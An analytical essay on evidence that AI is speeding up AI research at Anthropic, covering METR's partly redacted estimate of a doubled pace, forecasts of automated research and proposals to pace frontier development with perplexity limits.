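The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

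METR's overall figure of two also draws on evidence that it could not publish. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that a computer can grade.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

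People still directed the work. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon be able to. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

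### The missing evidence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

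Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark trend, which shows that something sped up but is the weakest part of the case. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup are largely hidden, so readers have to trust its judgement on the point that matters most for a feedback loop.

The assessment showed that Anthropic's public statements had lagged behind its private ones. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said the models might already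 have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who neither worked on the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, wrote the most detailed argument about what a doubling implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from growth in effective compute. Faster AI research raises only the part of that growth that comes from better algorithms. If algorithms had supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall growth rate to double. Cotra widens this range to two to three times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

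Finding better algorithms requires chips for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold acceleration then requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, she estimates that researchers would need to work roughly ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported.

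The answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If labour counted for one-third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill assumed in their work for Epoch AI, the same acceleration would require researchers to work 8 to 27 times as fast.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound depends on the returns to research. A doubled pace shows that the feedback loop has some strength, but a loop that later fades can also start fast, so one doubling is not enough to determine whether the acceleration will continue.

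The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence, reached a similar conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That is about 80% of a doubling if speed-ups multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. In the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

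All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than do without its automated ones. They tried several methods:

| Method | Main assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement | AI gets better at choosing experiments at the recent pace, with no further acceleration | July to September 2027 |
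| Labour speed-up | The speed-ups that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Task automation | Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is automated stay on trend | Late 2027 |
| Filtered simulation | Simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 are the right guide | February 2027 |

The last forecast moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2 times, which ruled out many of the fastest-growing histories. The methods rely heavily on data and reports from the same company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

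Zvi Mowshowitz, who had doubted the continuity assumption in 2025, was less surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he changed his expectations only slightly, because he thought the companies had been saying much the same for months. He wrote that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, unless the estimates are wrong, a bottleneck appears or the companies stop. He considers the unreleased models the most telling part of the public evidence, because they make it hard to argue, as someone could from the released models alone, that progress jumped once when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and otherwise carried on as before.

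### Sceptical readings

The strongest public counterargument comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts still in use in November 2026. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024, but a similar one appeared in late 2025. The simplest explanation might be that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale training in reasoning a year later than OpenAI did, in which case the field as a whole has not sped up twice.

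This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI accounts for most of the speed-up now, since METR had seen data on reinforcement learning and the compute it used. But METR's reasons for that judgement are redacted, so outsiders can't rule the alternative out.

Another reader, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.6 times as steep as before, also fitted well. On this reading, the pace did increase, but by less, and may have reached double its earlier rate only recently. The jump also bears on the assumption of continuous progress, because the extra compute used to train a larger model could explain it.

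*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) looked for the same effect at OpenAI, whose best models are not far behind Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's figures, its researchers were using about ten times as many tokens as in July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI assistance had doubled the pace at Anthropic, one would expect a larger effect at OpenAI.

OpenAI then published data that do show an acceleration. It measured how badly 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted text from its own code base before any later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, around seven times as fast. Better algorithms, larger training runs or more code in the training data could each have made pretraining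 improve faster, so the trend doesn't show that AI was the reason.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) questions whether benchmarks are informative about research. An extrapolation from benchmark scores suggested that by September the best models could complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with 80% reliability. In data from real work, the figure was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam finds that this gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. If so, AECI could double its pace while useful research ability rose more slowly. If the gap were fixed, both would grow at the same rate and the estimated speed-up would not change.

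### Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared

METR's estimate and Google DeepMind's October assessment of Gemini 4 Argon seem to contradict each other, but they did not measure the same thing.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed it | METR, with access to internal data and staff | The company itself |
| Index | AECI | General Capability Index |
| Comparison period | March 2024 to October 2025 | The company's historical trend |
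| Finding | About twice the earlier pace | No significant end-to-end acceleration |
| AI's role | Perhaps 80% of the speed-up | Automates parts of the work, with people involved |

The companies may differ. Anthropic's agents may be better at research, or its researchers may have reorganised their work around agents sooner. Its training may also depend more on experiments that AI can set up quickly.

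The comparison period could produce much of the gap by itself. Suppose two laboratories both go from 8 index points a year to 16, one in September 2024 and the other in October 2025. Compared with its average over the period METR used, the second laboratory has doubled its pace. The first spent six months of that period at the old speed and thirteen at the new one, averaging 13.5 points a year, so it appears to have sped up by a factor of only 1.2. An assessor might well conclude that the first laboratory had not accelerated significantly, though both improved equally. This example illustrates nostalgebraist's argument, which could apply to Google if its speed-up came early.

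Random scatter explains less. It can make an index look steady for most of a year despite a 25% speed-up, but a doubling that began in October 2025 should have been obvious long before Argon. If Anthropic's true figure is near 1.3, though, the findings could describe almost the same situation.

To settle the question, someone would have to score both companies' models on both indices, date each model by when staff could first use it rather than by its release, and compare the results over the same periods. An auditor could also measure algorithmic progress directly by training small models with each year's methods on a fixed amount of compute. Google DeepMind would need to publish the index values behind its trend, and Anthropic would need to publish the estimates it redacted. Even then, it would be difficult to determine how much AI contributed without records of which improvements depended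 on it. A laboratory could partly answer this by running comparable research projects with and without its best internal model.

### Capability against inputs

If METR is right, the doubled pace supports Shah and colleagues' assumption that AI could plausibly start to accelerate its own development. It counts against their assumption of approximate continuity only if capability also rose faster than inputs, including research done by AI.

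Training compute alone is a poor measure of those inputs. The clearest evidence of this came on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 training operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to better algorithms. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource for research, he wrote, but much of it goes into experiments that aren't counted in a model's training total.

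Suppose a laboratory trains two models a year apart with the same amount of compute, and its algorithms become three times as efficient in between. On a chart of capability against training compute, the second model would sit directly above the first, as though capability had jumped with no change in inputs. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so such a chart for Anthropic would show a break around October 2025 whatever caused the acceleration.

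Using effective compute removes that illusion but makes the test too easy to pass. Researchers measure an algorithmic gain by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same performance. If they attribute every unexpected improvement to better algorithms, capability will stay on its usual curve however suddenly the improvement came. The test therefore needs to account for how much research it took to find those algorithms.

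Cotra's assumptions give a rough idea of what to expect. The figures below suppose that algorithms supplied two-thirds of earlier growth and that labour and experimental compute matter equally, and they ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

| Speed-up of research labour | Expected speed-up of algorithmic progress | Expected speed-up overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 4× | 2× | 1.7× |
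| 10× | 3.2× | 2.4× |
| 12× | 3.5× | 2.6× |

If AI had only doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, the extra effort would be far too little to explain a doubled pace of progress. Hiring and other factors besides AI might explain the rest, but if they didn't, the doubled pace would be evidence against continuity. If researchers were working ten or twelve times as fast, capability rose no more than expected, and perhaps slightly less because ideas had become harder to find.

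The evidence does not distinguish well between these cases. Cotra's tenfold figure can't be used to test them, because she derived it from the doubled pace by assuming a smooth relationship. The twelvefold figure doesn't rely on that assumption, but it comes from staff voting with emoji. In July, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. His estimate is a lower bound, and colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

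The public evidence gives no strong reason to think that continuity failed at Anthropic, but it doesn't confirm that continuity held. A laboratory's own forecasts would be more useful. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results, and comparing such forecasts with the model's actual results would test the kind of continuity that safety planning needs.

### Limits on capability

Google DeepMind's April 2025 approach allows for AI progress accelerating and relies on safety research accelerating with it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have given some evidence of whether safety research was keeping pace there. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

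OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed restraining the pace instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, he suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on how well their models predict text and on other measurements. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

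Suppose a laboratory's inputs double every month and its safety review takes three months. Under the 2025 approach, inputs would double three times during each review unless AI shortened it. If the limits were instead one doubling apart and each step required a completed review, the laboratory could take only one step every three months, however fast its research went. Outside experts who worked slowly would then delay the next model rather than fall behind it.

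The main measure Pachocki suggests is perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower is better, and the logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss. Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs.

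Kaplan agrees that companies should share such measures, and published Anthropic's loss curve in response, but he sees three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining, which accounts for much of what makes models capable. Companies could easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a crude example of gaming a perplexity limit: a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but lose almost none of its ability. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman researchers, and a limit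 on perplexity would not prevent this.

Larsen and colleagues worry most about progress that companies accumulate but don't use while a limit is in force. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, doubling the pace would make them nine times as efficient. A six-month wait would then leave a threefold gain unused. A company could apply all of it to its next model as soon as the limit rose, or someone could steal it in the meantime. Capability would stay flat while research effort accumulated, then leap within a single training run, a jump that the continuity assumption rules out. They still favour the proposal, preferably with limits on algorithmic research as well.
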